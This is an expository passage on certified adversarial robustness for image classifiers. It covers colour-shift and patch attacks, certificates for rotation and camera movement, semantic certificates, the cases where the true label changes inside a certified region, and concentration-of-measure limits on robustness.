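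The attack tried up to 1,000 random pairs of colour shifts per image. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7% for a standard network, and from 87.3% to 8.4% for the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255, which that network didn't have, wouldn't have covered these changes. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1%.

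A hand-designed feature map could defeat this attack completely. If a program computes HOG features from the value channel alone, every colour-shifted copy has the same features as the original, so any classifier head gives both the same label. Ordinary greyscale conversion wouldn't work, because it turns pure red and pure blue into different greys although their values are equal. However, the designer has to anticipate the attack, and the classifier can no longer use colour to tell objects apart.

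Verifiers can also handle changes described by only a few parameters. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, certify networks against rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. For rotation, they work out how each pixel value depends on the angle and enclose the value between two straight lines. They fit the lines at sample angles, then move them apart far enough to enclose the values at the angles in between. If a value can change by at most 0.2 per degree, checking the middle of a one-degree interval leaves an uncertainty of 0.1. Cutting the interval into ten reduces the uncertainty to 0.01.

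These bounds form an extra first layer, so the proof includes the rotation. Splitting the range of angles is practical because the angle is the only parameter, whereas the verifier for Gaussian processes had to split the range of every pixel.

The table gives the share of images certified, in per cent, for several changes that a norm ball doesn't describe well.

| Change | Images | Certified |
|---|---|---|
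| Rotation up to 30° either way | MNIST | 98 |
| Rotation up to 10° either way | CIFAR-10 | 65 |
| Rotation up to 5° either way | TinyImageNet | 18 |
| Camera turned sideways by up to 5° | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| Camera turned sideways by up to 5° | Traffic signs | 0 |
| Any patch covering 2.4% of the image | Traffic signs | 60 |

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) certified no traffic signs for any of six kinds of camera movement, including shifts of up to a metre. The paper concludes that the networks aren't robust, but 178 of the checks on signs ran out of time, so the verifier may have caused at least some of the failures.

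A patch attacker can change a small region of the image in any way. The PatchCleanser defence covers different parts of the image with masks, placed so that at least one mask hides the whole patch. If the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks, no patch of that size can change the defended prediction. Ordinary networks often fail this test because they misclassify masked images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), training on masked images raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% for one network and from 1.7% to 53.5% for another. Each image took 666 runs of the network, which matches the number needed to apply 36 masks singly and in pairs. *CertMask* (2025) uses similar patch sizes for ImageNet, from 1% to 3% of the pixels.

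The traffic-sign patches were all digital. The certificate also covers a printed sticker, whatever its colours, as long as it stays within the permitted area. But the proof applies only if the rest of the image stays the same, and on a road the light and the camera angle also change.

Broader changes, such as those in shape or style, may have no formula in terms of pixels. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) use a model trained on images and captions. They define a direction, such as "more triangular", from two captions and move the image's features along it. The classification head is linear, so a formula gives the exact point at which the label changes. The model labelled one picture "gyoza" until its features had moved 0.77 of the way to "triangular gyoza", then labelled it "samosa".

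This certificate covers only the path through the features. A photograph of a real triangular gyoza may have features off that path, and the proof does not limit how far the encoder moves them.

### When the true label changes

A certificate can also cover too large a region. If the ball contains an image that belongs to another class, the classifier should change its answer there, but the certificate proves that it won't.

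In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such images around MNIST digits. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm took a similar training image of another digit, aligned the two, and moved the test image as far towards it as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

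The team then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that budget. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatic images, but agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but the original label was no longer right for many of the images the proof covered.

The problem also occurs at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, where the algorithm changed the human label for 21% of the images. The distilled network has a certified accuracy of 94.0% at that budget. If the 100 images are typical, at least 15% of test images are both certified and within 0.3 of an image of another digit, so the certificate guarantees that the network misclassifies that nearby image. The boosted trees' certificates at this budget have the same flaw. High certified accuracy at this budget is therefore a doubtful goal for any classifier.

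The budgets for photographs are smaller. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple with a change of ℓ2 length 19, far above the budget of 1 used to test LipNeXt. They also cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255, fooled people on CIFAR-10. Current certificates for photographs are probably too small to have this problem often, but the problem will matter more as the certified radii grow.

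Choosing a better distance doesn't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used such a distance would make no mistakes, given one example of each class.

### One image or many

Certificates apply to individual images, and certified accuracy estimates the share of new images that will receive one. The estimate assumes that new images come from the same source as the test set, and its precision depends on the number of images tested. Cohen and colleagues certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 images against rotation, which is consistent with a true share of about 56% to 74%. With 10,000 images, the uncertainty would be about one percentage point either way.

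A system can also certify each image as it arrives, even if an attacker has already altered it. The certificate proves that every image within ε of the received one gets the same label, including the original if the attacker stayed within ε. It doesn't prove that the attacker did.

Some newer methods give only a statistical guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the 1,950 noisy copies that smoothing uses to certify an image with a single one. They calibrate a quick test so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass it with a label that an attack has changed. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, the test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Choosing the label still took 50 noisy copies.

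The 5% is an average over all images, so the failures can be concentrated in one kind of image. If stop signs make up 2% of the images, every attacked stop sign could pass the test with the wrong label without breaking the guarantee. As with *RRISE*, the guarantee also assumes that the original images resemble the calibration data, and someone who attacks only stop signs violates that assumption. A certificate for each image is therefore safer wherever an attacker can choose the target.

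### Limits for every classifier

If two inputs have the same fixed features, no classifier head that uses only those features can tell them apart. Some results from probability theory also limit how robust any classifier can be, whatever features it uses. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in high-dimensional spaces most points lie close to any set that isn't very small.

Suppose images were random points whose coordinates all followed a standard normal distribution. If a classifier mislabels a share p of them, the share that lie within an ℓ2 distance ε of a mislabelled point is at least

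Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ε )

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about −2.33, so at ε = 4 the formula implies that an attacker can reach a mistake from at least 95% of all images. A change of 4 is relatively small, since a typical image with 3,072 coordinates has a length of about 55. The argument uses only the classifier's error rate.

Photographs aren't random points of this kind. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues proved a related limit for images that a smooth generative model makes from normally distributed random numbers. The same year, Shafahi and colleagues proved one for data on a sphere or in a cube, which is the shape of the set of all legal images. Their limit is strict when a class spreads over much of the cube and weakens as the class gets more concentrated.

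The main objection is that real images may be very concentrated. Almost every point in the cube looks like noise, so photographs fill only a tiny part of it. If each class formed tight clusters far from the others, a classifier could be both accurate and robust. The limit by Shafahi and colleagues wouldn't rule this out, because the density would be too high. The theorems don't settle whether natural photographs are arranged like this, which is an empirical question.

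The limits also apply to human judgement, since a person who labels images is a classifier too. In the normally distributed example, if the true labels divide the images into two equal classes, at least 90% of the images in each class are within 1.65 of the other class. A classifier that kept its label throughout a ball of that radius around an image would usually be wrong somewhere inside it. If people can label almost all photographs correctly after any change of a given size, photographs can't satisfy the assumptions that would make robustness at that size impossible.
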